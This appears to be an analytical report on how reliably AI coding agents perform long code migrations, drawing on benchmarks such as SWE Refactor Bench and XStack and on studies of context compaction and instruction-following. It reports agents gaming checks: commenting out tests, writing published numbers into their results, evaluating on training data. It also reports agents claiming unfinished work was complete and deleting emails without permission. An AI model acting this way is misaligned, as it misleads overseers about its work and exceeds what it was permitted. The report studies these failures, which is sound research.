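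If an extra check catches a share $c$ of the mistakes that would otherwise have ruined the run, and the agent repairs all of those, only the remaining share, $1 - c$, can still cause failure. The horizon in the formula then grows from $h$ to $h/(1-c)$. With a check that catches 90% of these mistakes, a 27-hour horizon becomes 270 hours, and success on a 40-hour job rises from 36% to 90%.

The gain from catching mistakes depends on which kinds are caught as well as how many. If one fatal mistake in ten is a lost detail that no test covers, even tests that catch all the others can only multiply the horizon by ten. In a long migration, the mistakes left at the end will tend to be those that the compiler and the tests can't detect, which fits the 19 regressions in Bun.

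Those regressions also show a limit to any measure that scores a run as a success or a failure. A single lost detail violates the preservation condition. If an agent had a 99.9% chance of translating each of Bun's 1,448 files perfectly, independently of the others, it would have only a 23% chance of getting the whole set right. The rewrite failed the preservation condition, but people use it. For a job of that size, the number and seriousness of the faults are more useful to know than the chance of having none.

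### Whether agents get worse as they go

An agent might be more likely to slip in the tenth hour of a migration than in the first, because a model's performance degrades as its context window fills. Ord at first thought the failure rate was roughly constant, but in 2026 he concluded that it falls as a task goes on, because METR's curves flatten out for long tasks.

Zhao shows that the curves can't support that conclusion, because they compare short tasks with different, longer tasks rather than following one task from start to finish. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 2 hours and the other half have a half-life of 50 hours, with a constant failure rate in each group. An agent would succeed on 74% of two-hour tasks. If the overall failure rate were constant, it would succeed on 54% of four-hour tasks, but in this example it would succeed on 60%. The hard tasks account for most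 of the early failures, so the curve flattens even though the agent never becomes more reliable during a task.

Zhao's alternative uses repeated attempts at the same task. If the failure rate is constant, completing a four-hour task twice is as hard as completing one eight-hour task of the same kind, so requiring two successes should halve the time horizon. If the failure rate rises during a task, the eight-hour task is harder than two four-hour ones, and requiring two successes shortens the horizon by less than half. If the rate falls, the horizon shortens by more than half.

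In METR's original data, the horizons of all five frontier models shrank by less than half when Zhao compared attempts from separate batches. This counts against a constant or falling failure rate, but only under several assumptions that the data can't confirm. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. Even the result from the original data doesn't prove that agents become more likely to fail the longer they work. It could also occur if human time is a poor guide to difficulty, and an agent always solves some tasks but never solves others of the same length, much as GPT-5 did.

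Separate evidence suggests that the time a task takes a human is an uneven guide to its difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the AIs. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours therefore adds much more difficulty than going from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases. Dividing a two-day migration into half-hour pieces should thus help a great deal, but dividing those pieces again may gain little.

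### When passing the tests isn't enough

All these success rates depend on what counts as success. One common standard is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source projects, each with tests that a correct fix should pass. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models. They didn't know which changes came from AI. About half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge.

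That estimate accounts for reviewers' inconsistency. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a 34% acceptance rate became a score of 50%. The adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than the test scores.

Maintainers rejected changes mainly because the code was poor (including verbose code and departures from the project's standards), because it broke other code in the project, or because it didn't properly fix the original problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but much of the gain came from fixes that worked but were poorly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models.

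The study's lesson for migrations is that a change can pass its tests and still have a functional fault that someone who knows the project will notice. The 24-point gap is a poor guide to the size of the gap in a migration, because the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, the agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was from 2025. A migration team also has the old program to compare against. On the other hand, maintainers can read 17 lines closely, but nobody could do the same for Bun's million. METR found only weak evidence that the gap was widening over time, and the trend was indistinguishable from noise when METR looked only at the leading model of each period.

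Agents can also pass tests by cheating, as Spotify's Honk did when it commented tests out. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that METR couldn't reliably estimate its time horizon. The estimate was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with those runs excluded, and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. A team that checks only whether its tests pass is in effect counting cheating as success.

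Work without automatic tests is harder still for current models. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models averaged 65% in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82% the following month while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models Hong tested met the employee standard on any task.

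These tasks have little in common with porting code, so the scores are almost no help in predicting how often a migration will succeed. It is more relevant that the models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. If coding agents do the same, an agent's belief that its migration is finished is weak evidence that it is, and there is good reason to have someone else review the work, though a second agent may share some of the same preferences.

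METR found a similar divide in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Some migration work, such as translating a function and making its test pass, resembles the tasks on which horizons are growing fastest, but migrations also require judgement, such as deciding which undocumented behaviours customers rely on.

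*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Ramez Naam (2026), argues that the divide is large enough to make forecasts based on METR's chart useless for real work. The 80% horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that difference must come from the extrapolation, and the internal work was research, which is harder to check than most migrations. But a company's old codebase has more in common with the messy projects inside OpenAI and Google than with a self-contained test, so planning a migration around a 27-hour horizon would be unwise.

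## How migration benchmarks work and what they found

METR's tasks only partly resemble migrations, but several research groups have built benchmarks from real migrations. Each benchmark gives agents working software to migrate and then measures the result. Reported success rates range from about 5% to 99%, partly because the groups define success differently.

### The three stages of SWE Refactor Bench

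SWE Refactor Bench has the strictest definition of migration. An agent has 6 to 30 hours to migrate one of 20 open-source projects, which range from an 803-line upload server to SQLite. The agent works alone and without internet access in a container, a sealed-off environment that holds the original code, the tools for both stacks and the instructions. Hong and colleagues also removed each project's record of past changes, because it might describe someone else's attempt at the same migration.

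The agent can run the original program and compare it with its own version, but never sees the scoring tests. When the agent stops or runs out of time, its source code goes through three stages.

The migration audit checks the migration condition by having OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the old and new code and answer five to ten questions, such as whether any C code remains in the build. The model answers each question three times, and the majority verdict counts. A submission that fails any question scores zero.

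The next step is a fixed test suite with 130,118 checks across the 20 tasks, and a submission has to pass every check for its task. The researchers recorded the expected answers by running the original programs. The number of checks depends on how much of a program's behaviour a script can observe and has little to do with the program's size. GraphHopper, a route planner with almost 95,000 lines, has 113 checks, while a web application with 2,261 lines has 21,769.

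In the last stage, six other coding agents get an hour each with both codebases to look for differences that the fixed tests missed. Five of these verifiers each search an assigned area, such as the web addresses a program responds to, and the sixth can search anywhere. To reject a submission, a verifier has to provide an executable test that passes on the original system and fails on the migrated one, and the test has to give the same result three times.

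The score for one submission is

$$S = \mathbf{1}[g = \text{pass}] \cdot \mathbf{1}[r_i = 1 \text{ for all } i] \cdot \left(0.4 + 0.6 \cdot \frac{s}{6}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the audit's verdict, $r_i$ is the share of checks passed in group $i$ of the test suite, and $s$ is the number of verifiers that found no counterexample. Each $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in its brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

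Suppose a submission passes the audit and every fixed check, and two of the six verifiers then find a counterexample. The other four find nothing, so it scores $0.4 + 0.6 \times 4/6 = 0.8$. If it had failed a single fixed check, it would have scored 0. Hong and colleagues call a submission accepted only if all six verifiers find nothing, so this one would not be accepted. They multiply the scores by 100 and average them over the tasks.

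### 28 accepted migrations in 520 attempts

The researchers tested eight models, several of them at more than one effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts. This made 26 configurations. Each configuration attempted each task once, for a total of 520 runs.

The audit passed 340 of the 520 runs. Of those, 88 also passed every fixed check, and 28 (5.4% of all runs) passed all six verifiers. The accepted runs came from only 7 of the 20 tasks. Another 30 runs passed every fixed check but failed the audit, so a benchmark using only tests would have counted 118 successes.

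Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produced 16 of the 28. Its best configuration scored 47.0 out of 100, with 5 accepted migrations, at an average cost of $75 per task. GPT-5.6 Sol came next with 28.5, at $144 per task. Kimi K3 scored only 19.5, even though it passed 93.9% of the checks on average, slightly more than Opus 5's 92.8%.

| Kind of migration | Runs | Passed the audit | Also passed every fixed check | Accepted | Average score |
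|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build tool | 78 | 63 | 34 | 6 | 31.4 |
| Platform | 78 | 45 | 17 | 4 | 17.2 |
| Framework | 182 | 132 | 25 | 14 | 12.0 |
| Language | 182 | 100 | 12 | 4 | 5.6 |
| All | 520 | 340 | 88 | 28 | 13.4 |

Agents' build-tool and framework migrations were accepted at the same rate, one run in 13. The build-tool migrations scored much higher because far more of them passed the fixed checks and earned partial credit, although the verifiers then rejected most of those.

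Most framework migrations failed the fixed checks. Of 182 attempts, 132 replaced the old framework, but only 25 of those reproduced all the recorded behaviour, and only 14 of the 25 also passed the verifiers' checks. This fits the difficulty described earlier, that much of what a framework does doesn't appear in the application's code.

Nine of those 14 successes came from the 803-line upload server. Agents actually migrated it in 13 attempts, and all 13 versions passed every fixed check. On the other six framework tasks, 119 of 156 attempts replaced the framework, 12 of those passed every fixed check, and the verifiers accepted 5. Without the upload server, the average score for framework migrations falls from 12.0 to 6.8, close to the score for language migrations.

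The other successes were just as concentrated. All six accepted build-tool migrations came from one project, and so did all four accepted platform migrations. Three of the four accepted language migrations were from JavaScript to its close variant TypeScript. The other six language tasks yielded one accepted migration in 156 attempts.

Agents' success seems to depend more on how much code has to change than on the size of the codebase. The four successful platform migrations were all on QuickJS, a JavaScript engine of about 89,000 lines, but no agent passed every check when rewriting sqlparse, a Python library of 4,393 lines, in Go.

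### XStack: moving machine-learning code to different chips

Most published machine-learning code uses PyTorch, a Python framework, and runs on graphics processors (GPUs), mainly NVIDIA's. Google's rival chips, TPUs, usually run code written in another framework, JAX. *XStack* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could move 20 PyTorch projects to JAX and TPUs, changing both the framework and the hardware.

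PyTorch and JAX organise code differently, so an agent can't simply translate a model line by line. A PyTorch model is an object that holds its own weights, the numbers it learns in training, and the program runs one step at a time. A JAX model is a function that takes its weights as input, and a compiler processes the program before it runs.

Success in XStack means reproducing a scientific result. Each original project trains a model and reports a number, such as its accuracy. The migrated version must repeat the training at full scale and reach about the same number. It can't match exactly, because training involves chance. For example, a project called makemore reports an error of about 1.92, but eight runs of its unmodified code averaged 1.989, so the original code would have failed a limit of 1.92. Cai and colleagues set the limit at 2.023, two standard deviations above the eight-run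 average.

The agent gets a TPU machine with no machine-learning software and has to install everything. The researchers don't tell it which number they will check or what value it must reach. Afterwards, they run the migrated code on a clean machine. If the number reaches the required value, two model judges review the run. One checks that the number came from the right experiment, and the other looks for cheating. The trained weights also have to load into the original PyTorch model.

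Because the target is hidden, an agent might migrate the code correctly but run a different experiment from the one the researchers grade. Agents that fail therefore get a second phase, in which they receive a description of the right experiment but can edit only the script that starts it. The first phase produced 30 passes in 140 attempts, and the second added 16. The weights from two of those 46 runs wouldn't load, which left 44 passes, or 31% of attempts.

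| Agent | Reached the target number (of 20) | Passed (of 20) | Cost of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 15 | $1,844 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 9 | $323 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 | 8 | $37 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 12 | 5 | $32 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 10 | 4 | $283 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7 | 2 | $40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4 | 1 | $10 |

Agents reached the target number in 82 of the 140 attempts, but the judges found that nearly half of these apparent successes were not real. One agent wrote the published number into its results beside its own. Another tested its model on its training data. In the second phase, the most common offence was rewriting the migrated code inside the one script the agent could still edit.

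More expensive agents generally did better. Each tenfold increase in cost went with a rise of about 25 percentage points in the pass rate, and cost accounted for about two-thirds of the variation between agents ($R^2 = 0.66$). This trend is based on only seven agents. It also compares different models, so it doesn't show that spending more on the same model helps. There are large exceptions to the trend, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which passed twice as many projects as Muse Spark 1.3 for about an eighth of the cost.

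Part of the money spent on Opus 5 went toward checking its work. The model ran each project's experiment to the end and compared its result with the published one before submitting. GPT-5.6 Sol estimated that the full run of one project, nanochat, would take a few hours, and submitted its migration without running it. That migration failed, while Opus 5's passed.

### Whether the new hardware is what makes it hard

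JAX also runs on GPUs, so Cai and colleagues could test the change of framework separately from the change of hardware. In an earlier experiment, GPT-5.5 moved 12 small PyTorch projects to JAX on the same kind of chip and passed 116 of 117 checks. The checks were strict, requiring, for example, that the old and new versions produce the same outputs from the same weights and load each other's saved models. The researchers concluded that the difficulty comes from changing framework and hardware together, not from translation alone.

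The comparison is weak because most of the projects differed between the two experiments. Five appear in both, and GPT-5.5 passed every check on four of them. On TPUs, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also passed four of the five each, while the other five agents together passed in 8 of 25 attempts. These projects therefore show no sign that TPUs made the job harder for the two strongest agents. However, five projects are too few to settle the question, and the checks also differed, since only the TPU version required training to a published result.

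*T2J-BENCH* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. Its 63 tasks also involve moving PyTorch code to JAX while staying on the GPU, but agents are far from solving them. The projects are more complicated than most in the earlier GPU test. Some train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and others are engines that answer many requests at once. Agents had three hours per task.

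T2J-Bench gives partial credit:

$$R = s_{\text{spec}} \times (0.5\, s_{\text{num}} + 0.5\, s_{\text{beh}})$$

The first factor is the share of structural checks that the new code passes, and it is zero if the code secretly still relies on PyTorch. The other two measure how closely the new code's calculations and its behaviour over a whole run match the original's, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The best of 20 combinations of model and harness scored 0.676, while a correct solution that the researchers wrote scored 0.980. The best agent scored 0.927 on structure but only 0.670 on the calculations, because much of its code was structured correctly but produced the wrong numbers.

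Extra rounds of work didn't reliably improve the migrations. When Feng and colleagues gave that agent a second round, its score fell to 0.628, and after a third round it was about 0.60. A harness that made the agent compare its code with the running original scored higher, at 0.723 with the same model.

### Larger programs and newer versions of Java

*RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measured how success depends on program size. Agents translated 21 programs into another language. The hidden tests interact with each program only through the command line or web requests, so the same tests work on the original and the translation, as Bun's tests did. Translations of programs under 10,000 lines passed 91.3% of their tests on average, those of programs between 10,000 and 50,000 lines passed 66.9%, and those of larger programs passed 15.3%.

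The drop is large, but the models tested were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both from late 2025. The agents also stopped well before the four-hour limit for each program, with average runs of 16 to 39 minutes depending on the agent. On Hugo, a website generator with 122,000 lines, Codex stopped after writing 1,059 lines. SWE Refactor Bench can't show whether newer models still struggle with programs this large, because its largest language task has about 40,000 lines. The Bun rewrite, at more than 500,000 lines, shows that a newer model can handle a codebase that large when a person directs it and the agents have a good test suite.

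The easiest of these migrations upgrades a project to a newer version of the same language. *MigrationBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,102 projects written for Java 8 and tested agents on migrating 300 of the harder ones to Java 17. A script can check which version a project was compiled for, because compiled Java files carry a version number. It also checks that the project builds, that its own tests pass and that the agent hasn't renamed or removed any tests.

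Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 72% of the projects by this standard. When the researchers also required the latest major version of every dependency, the success rate fell to 15%. Explicit instructions and a source of current version numbers raised it to 53%, which means much of the difficulty came from information the model lacked. These success rates are weak evidence of preserved behaviour, because half of the 300 projects have fewer than nine test cases and an agent could break a lot of functionality without failing any of them.

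### How much the results can support

SWE Refactor Bench gives a migration that fails one check in thousands a score of zero, the same as a project the agent never touched. Of the 520 runs, 140 passed at least 99% of their checks but not all of them, and 18 of those failed exactly one. Hong and colleagues defend this scoring by arguing that other software depends on these programs, and a replacement that is wrong once in a thousand calls will break some of it. That's a reasonable standard for software that nobody will inspect before release. A company with developers available to finish the migration would care more about how much work is left, so it would find the near misses valuable.

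The percentage of tests passed can understate an agent's work as well as overstate it. In RepoMod-Bench, one translation of a tool that counts lines of code was competent except that its counts were off by one, and it passed only 3.6% of the tests.

A more serious weakness is that SWE Refactor Bench has no reference solutions. The researchers confirmed that each original program passes its own checks, but on seven of the 20 tasks no submission passed both the audit and every fixed check. Some of those seven may be close to impossible under the rules. The benchmark also has no human score to compare with, so it's unclear how a team of engineers would do in the same number of hours.

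The ranking of models is less certain than the overall result, because each configuration attempted each task only once. Opus 5 scored 47.0 at its second-highest effort setting and 31.0 at its highest, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.0, 9.5 and 28.5 as effort rose through its top three settings. Greater effort may sometimes hurt, but chance could also produce this pattern. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* reports that on other coding tasks, models are two to three times as likely to succeed at least once in three tries as to succeed all three times. Opus 5's average across all five of its settings, 32.3 with 16% of submissions accepted, is a fairer estimate of its ability than its best result.

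A model's score also depends on its harness. GPT-5.2 passed 30% of the RepoMod-Bench tests in Codex and 43% in OpenCode, an open-source harness. SWE Refactor Bench tested each model in only one harness, so the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could partly be due to differences between Claude Code and Codex.

Two of the benchmarks depend on model judges. To test the audit, two software engineering researchers judged 156 submissions without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreed with it on 89.7% of them. The model was stricter in 14 of the 16 disagreements, but 12 of those 14 submissions also failed the fixed checks, so the audit's strictness alone could have caused at most two rejections in the sample. Each researcher judged different tasks, so the study doesn't show how often two people would agree.

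XStack relies much more heavily on its judges. They rejected 56 of the 102 results that reached the target number. Cai and colleagues checked many of these rejections by hand and found them sound, but don't give an agreement rate. If the judges were too strict, the true pass rate would be between 31% and 59%.

The verifiers in SWE Refactor Bench can hardly be too strict, since they have to produce a test that runs. But they can miss problems, so the number of accepted migrations depends on which verifiers are used. Without the two strongest verifiers, 46 migrations would have been accepted instead of 28.

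All these agents worked without human help, and most also worked without the tests that would decide their score. Agents on real projects often get more support. In the Bun rewrite, for example, they could run the full test suite, and Sumner adjusted their instructions along the way. The 252 genuine migrations that failed the fixed checks in SWE Refactor Bench might have done much better under those conditions. The 88 that passed matter more to a company in Sumner's position, because the verifiers found a lost behaviour in 60 of them. The agents had produced those 88 without seeing the tests. Code that an agent has repaired until the tests pass could easily have more lost behaviours, since the repairs only fix what the tests cover.

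The models in these studies are no longer the best available. None of the published results include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI calls state of the art in software engineering, or any of the Claude Fable models, one of which translated Bun. Hong and colleagues published their results in August 2026, and at METR's latest rate, time horizons have roughly doubled since then. A score of 47.0 is probably out of date, although there is no way to convert a longer time horizon into a benchmark score. Future scores may not be directly comparable with current ones, because if newer models also take over as verifiers, they will find more counterexamples and the same migration will score lower.

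## Missed details: behaviour lost in the move

Many of the migrations that SWE Refactor Bench rejected were nearly right. Some agents replaced an entire framework but failed only one check. Hong and colleagues describe several of these single-check failures in detail, and real users would have complained about most of them.

### How close the agents came

The table covers the 340 runs that replaced the old stack and shows what share reached each level on the fixed test suite. The last column shows how many checks fail at that level on a task with 6,500 checks, which is about the average number per task.

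| Checks passed | Share of the 340 runs | Failures left out of 6,500 |
|---|---|---|
| At least half | 91% | up to 3,250 |
| At least 99% | 58% | up to 65 |
| At least 99.9% | 36% | up to 6 |
| All | 26% | none |

A migration with a 99.9% pass rate can still fail several checks, and how many depends on the total. With 6,500 checks, that rate leaves six or seven failures. On a web application with 21,769 checks, it leaves about 22. On PyCryptodome, a cryptography library with 381 checks, a single failure lowers the rate to 99.7%.

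Of the 123 runs that passed at least 99.9% of their checks, 35 still failed at least one. The 140 runs that passed at least 99% of their checks, but not all, had a median of 12.5 failures.

Of the 18 runs that failed exactly one check, at least nine failed one of the same two checks. Four models lost the same detail in the web application, and five models lost another in PyCryptodome. The other 21 attempts at PyCryptodome passed everything, so one check accounts for every failure on that task. The models came from several companies, which suggests that these losses depend more on where the two stacks differ than on which model does the migration. Repeating a migration with a different model may therefore reproduce the same fault.

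### Five losses and where they came from

**Framework defaults.** The web application is Conduit, a demonstration blogging site that agents moved from Vue to React. The original puts each page's address after a # sign, so opening `/` leads to `/#/`. This is the default in Vue 2's usual router. The React versions stayed at `/`. Browsers don't send the part after the # to the server, so only code running in the page can use it, and the new code didn't read it. According to Hong and colleagues, this breaks every bookmark and shared link to the site. A reader who follows an old link to an article would presumably land on the front page.

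**Library quirks.** ChartMuseum stores packages for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. It accepts uploads at one address in two forms, either a web form with the file inside or the file alone, and it uses a label called the Content-Type header to tell them apart. A form usually arrives with a label such as `multipart/form-data; boundary=xyz`. Gin, the old framework, cuts off the label at the first space or semicolon. After an agent moved ChartMuseum to a framework called chi, the new code cut it off only at the semicolon. The two versions agree until a client sends this:

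```
Content-Type: multipart/form-data ; boundary=xyz
```

The new version keeps the extra space, so it doesn't recognise the form and passes it to the code for plain files. Uploads from a script that writes the header this way now go wrong, even though the script's user has changed nothing.

The other quirk concerns go-yaml, which reads YAML, a text format for settings and data. It recognises dates using Go's standard date function, which accepts a comma as well as a point before fractions of a second. So go-yaml reads `2001-12-14T21:59:43,10Z` as a date, while one agent's translation into the language Zig reads it as ordinary text. A program that compares that date with another would then receive text instead of a date.

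**Packaging data.** Five agents that moved PyCryptodome from the build tool setuptools to Meson produced a package with an empty long description. PyPI, the public catalogue of Python packages, shows that description on the project's page, so the page would be blank. Programs that already use the library would still work, but the blank page would be a problem for the maintainers and for anyone deciding whether to trust the package.

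**Side effects.** SQLite can write changes to a separate log before copying them into the database. In this mode it keeps two extra files, ending in `-wal` and `-shm`. When the user copies the changes across and returns to the ordinary mode, the original deletes both files. The version that an agent moved to WASI deletes only the `-wal` file. Every query still gives the right answer, so this is probably the mildest of the five losses. The leftover `-shm` file could still cause problems for scripts that clean up or compare folders, or that check for the file to see whether the database is in use.

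The fixed checks caught the changed address and the blank description. The other three losses were in migrations that had passed every fixed check, and only the verifying agents found them. The SQLite migration was the only one of 26 attempts to pass all the fixed checks.

### Requirements that exist only as behaviour

Most of these details, like Flask's default redirect status code, don't appear in the application's own code. The comma rule is in Go's date function and the header rule is in Gin. There is strong evidence that this makes the details easy to miss, because anyone can rerun the counterexamples as tests. But it doesn't fully explain why the agents missed them, since every agent had the original program in its container and could have run it alongside the migrated version.

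Written requirements don't make agents reliable either. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine models 69 long tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps in which the agent builds on its own earlier code. Thirteen of the tasks are migrations, such as moving a web application from version 4.0 of the Rails framework to version 8.1 in stages. In 20 others, the agent builds a program to a published standard and then updates it to each later version. The models completed 13.9% of their attempts at the migrations but only 2.9% of their attempts at the tasks with a published standard. Those tasks may be harder partly because the agent also has to write the whole program from scratch, but the low completion rate still suggests that missing documentation isn't the main problem.

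In one migration, GPT-6 Astra upgraded Guice, a Java library, from version 2.0 to 5.1 without being asked, and the upgrade changed how the application handled two web requests. In another attempt at the same task, an agent made the same upgrade. The required behaviour was undocumented in both attempts, but the second agent noticed the change because it compared the result with the original application, and it reversed the change.

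Sometimes an agent notices a discrepancy and dismisses it. In another of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program return "not a number" where the documentation called for 0. It accepted the result because the previous release's code also returned "not a number", and it stopped with more than three hours left. Preserving the old code's behaviour is usually right in a migration, but here the new version was supposed to change it.

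### Instructions that disappear during long runs

An agent that works for hours will fill its context window, probably several times. Most harnesses handle this with compaction, in which a model summarises the work so far and the agent continues from the summary without the earlier context. Any detail left out of the summary is lost unless the agent can find it again.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by running four models in one harness on three sets of long tasks and forcing compaction at different points. Compacting earlier made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of a million tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, did worse with early compaction on one of the three sets, scoring 0.38 instead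 of about 0.60.

The summaries did lose rules, though. In two tasks that involved rebuilding an existing program, the first message contained three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three, and the tenth left out about two. Salle and colleagues also looked at real sessions between programmers and agents, where compaction dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

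They attribute the difference to where the information is kept. The agent can reread its progress from files, but a rule the user typed may exist only in the conversation. The same reasoning applies to a migration. The old program stays on disk, so an agent that has forgotten how it handles dates can reread the code or run it. The agent is more likely to lose an instruction such as "old links must keep working", or anything it learned from running the old program but never wrote down.

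Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found heavier losses than Salle and colleagues did. They inserted 15 constraints into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, had a model summarise each conversation, and checked whether the constraint was still there. On average, 17% of the constraints survived. They also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real bug reports and feature requests, using the coding sessions that followed. No summariser kept more than 28.6% of those. Most of the summarisers were small open-weight models, which probably explains much of the gap between the two studies.

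In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the constraint. When the researchers kept constraints in a separate list and added them back after each summary, more than 90% survived in controlled tests, which is good evidence that the problem lies in the summary.

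Agents also ignore instructions that are still in their context. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two codebases. In most of them, a settings file told the agent to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. Agents never wrote the comment without the instruction, but even with it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 included the comment in only roughly 60–68% of functions on the main codebase. The file's length (25 or 500 lines), the instruction's position in the file, and a contradictory instruction in another file made no detectable difference.

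Compliance fell as the agent wrote more code, with each further function lowering the odds of following the instruction by about 5.6% on average. If an agent included the comment in 75% of first functions, it would include it in about 63% ten functions later and 49% after twenty. The actual decline was less regular. Much of it came in the first three or four functions, and one of the three larger tasks showed no steady decline. McMillan noticed the pattern while analysing the data rather than setting out to test it, so it needs to be replicated. The sessions were also short, with a median of 14 turns, so a full context window is an unlikely explanation.

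Compliance was lowest, at 45%, on the one task that mainly involved changing existing code. It was 71% on a comparable task that involved writing new code. One task of each kind is too few to conclude that compliance would also be low in migrations.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that an agent told to run the tests after every edit does so for the first few turns and then stops, even though the instruction is still in its context. The agent's developers saw this consistently in sessions with more than 15 tool calls.

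The evidence from real projects is broader but less precise. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected instruction files for Copilot, Claude Code and Codex from public projects, along with the changes the agents then made. They generated scripts to check whether the changes followed 2,053 of the instructions. The average compliance rate was 59.8%, but agents followed 54.4% of these instructions every time and never followed 37.3%.

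If agents were gradually forgetting instructions, there should be more instructions that they follow only some of the time. The split suggests that agents disregard certain instructions from the start, perhaps because those instructions are vague or conflict with the agents' habits. Small numbers explain some of the split, since the median instruction applied to only three changes. But among instructions with at least five relevant changes, 86% were still at one extreme or the other. A more serious problem is that only 71% of the scripts in a hand-checked sample tested what the instruction said, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

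These studies are good evidence that agents lose instructions during long runs. They are much weaker evidence that context limits cause agents to lose the old system's behaviour, because none of them measured that. The closest evidence is an anecdote in *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*. Its author asked an agent to reproduce one script's functions in another and found that it sometimes left some out because of its own understanding of the task. The author also had to keep reminding the agent to reread its instruction file. The models were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, both from 2025.

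### Stopping when the visible tests pass

Agents seldom run out of time. In Zeng and colleagues' tasks, each step had a limit of two to four hours, and only 12% of the failed steps ended within five minutes of that limit. The researchers classified a sample of the agents' final reports. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it listed specific failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.

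Agents usually stopped once a set of tests passed, either the sample tests that came with the task or tests they had written. This is risky when the visible tests cover little of what matters. One task involved computing the layout of web pages, including floats, which are elements that text flows around. The sample tests had two cases for floats and the hidden tests had 22. Claude Fable 5.1 stopped after passing all the sample tests, but its code got the sizes of floats wrong.

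An agent may even stop before all the visible tests pass. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a C compiler in Rust. Near the end of its time, it chose to submit the work as final with 778 of 780 visible tests passing, and it scored zero.

Passing tests that the agent wrote itself is also weak evidence that its code is correct, since those tests can repeat the agent's misunderstanding. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a program in stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests. Among stages where some attempts passed the agent's own tests and others failed them, the attempts that passed did only slightly better on the hidden tests, at 52.9% against 47.9%.

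It is well established that agents stop while faults remain and time is available, but it is less clear that more time would help. Zeng and colleagues compared passing and failing attempts by the same model at the same step and found that both took about equally long. The passing attempts differed mainly in what the agent checked its work against, such as an independent test suite or another version of the program. Newer models may also be getting better at judging when they have finished. When Claude Opus 5.5 reported a step as complete and named no problem, it was wrong 26% of the time, compared with 82% for Grok 4.7.

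SWE Refactor Bench did not show agents the scoring tests, so they had to decide for themselves when the migration was done. If a dozen pages of Conduit loaded correctly, an agent could easily have concluded that it was finished without ever opening an old link.

### Handing in work that was never run

XStack offers the best view of this failure, because each of its projects has one main experiment that an agent can run from start to finish. Cai and colleagues had a model read each graded run, including its log and the changed code, and assign the failure to a class. These are the main ones:

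| Class | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Scope miss | The agent ran a different experiment or migrated only part of the project, for example a small Shakespeare demonstration instead of the full language model |
| Incomplete transfer | The agent trained the right model but never ran the main evaluation |
| Scale deviation | The agent ran the right experiment at a different size, for example with fewer training steps |
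| Fidelity gap | The right experiment ran, but its result fell short of the original's |
| Runtime crash | The program stopped with an error or hung |
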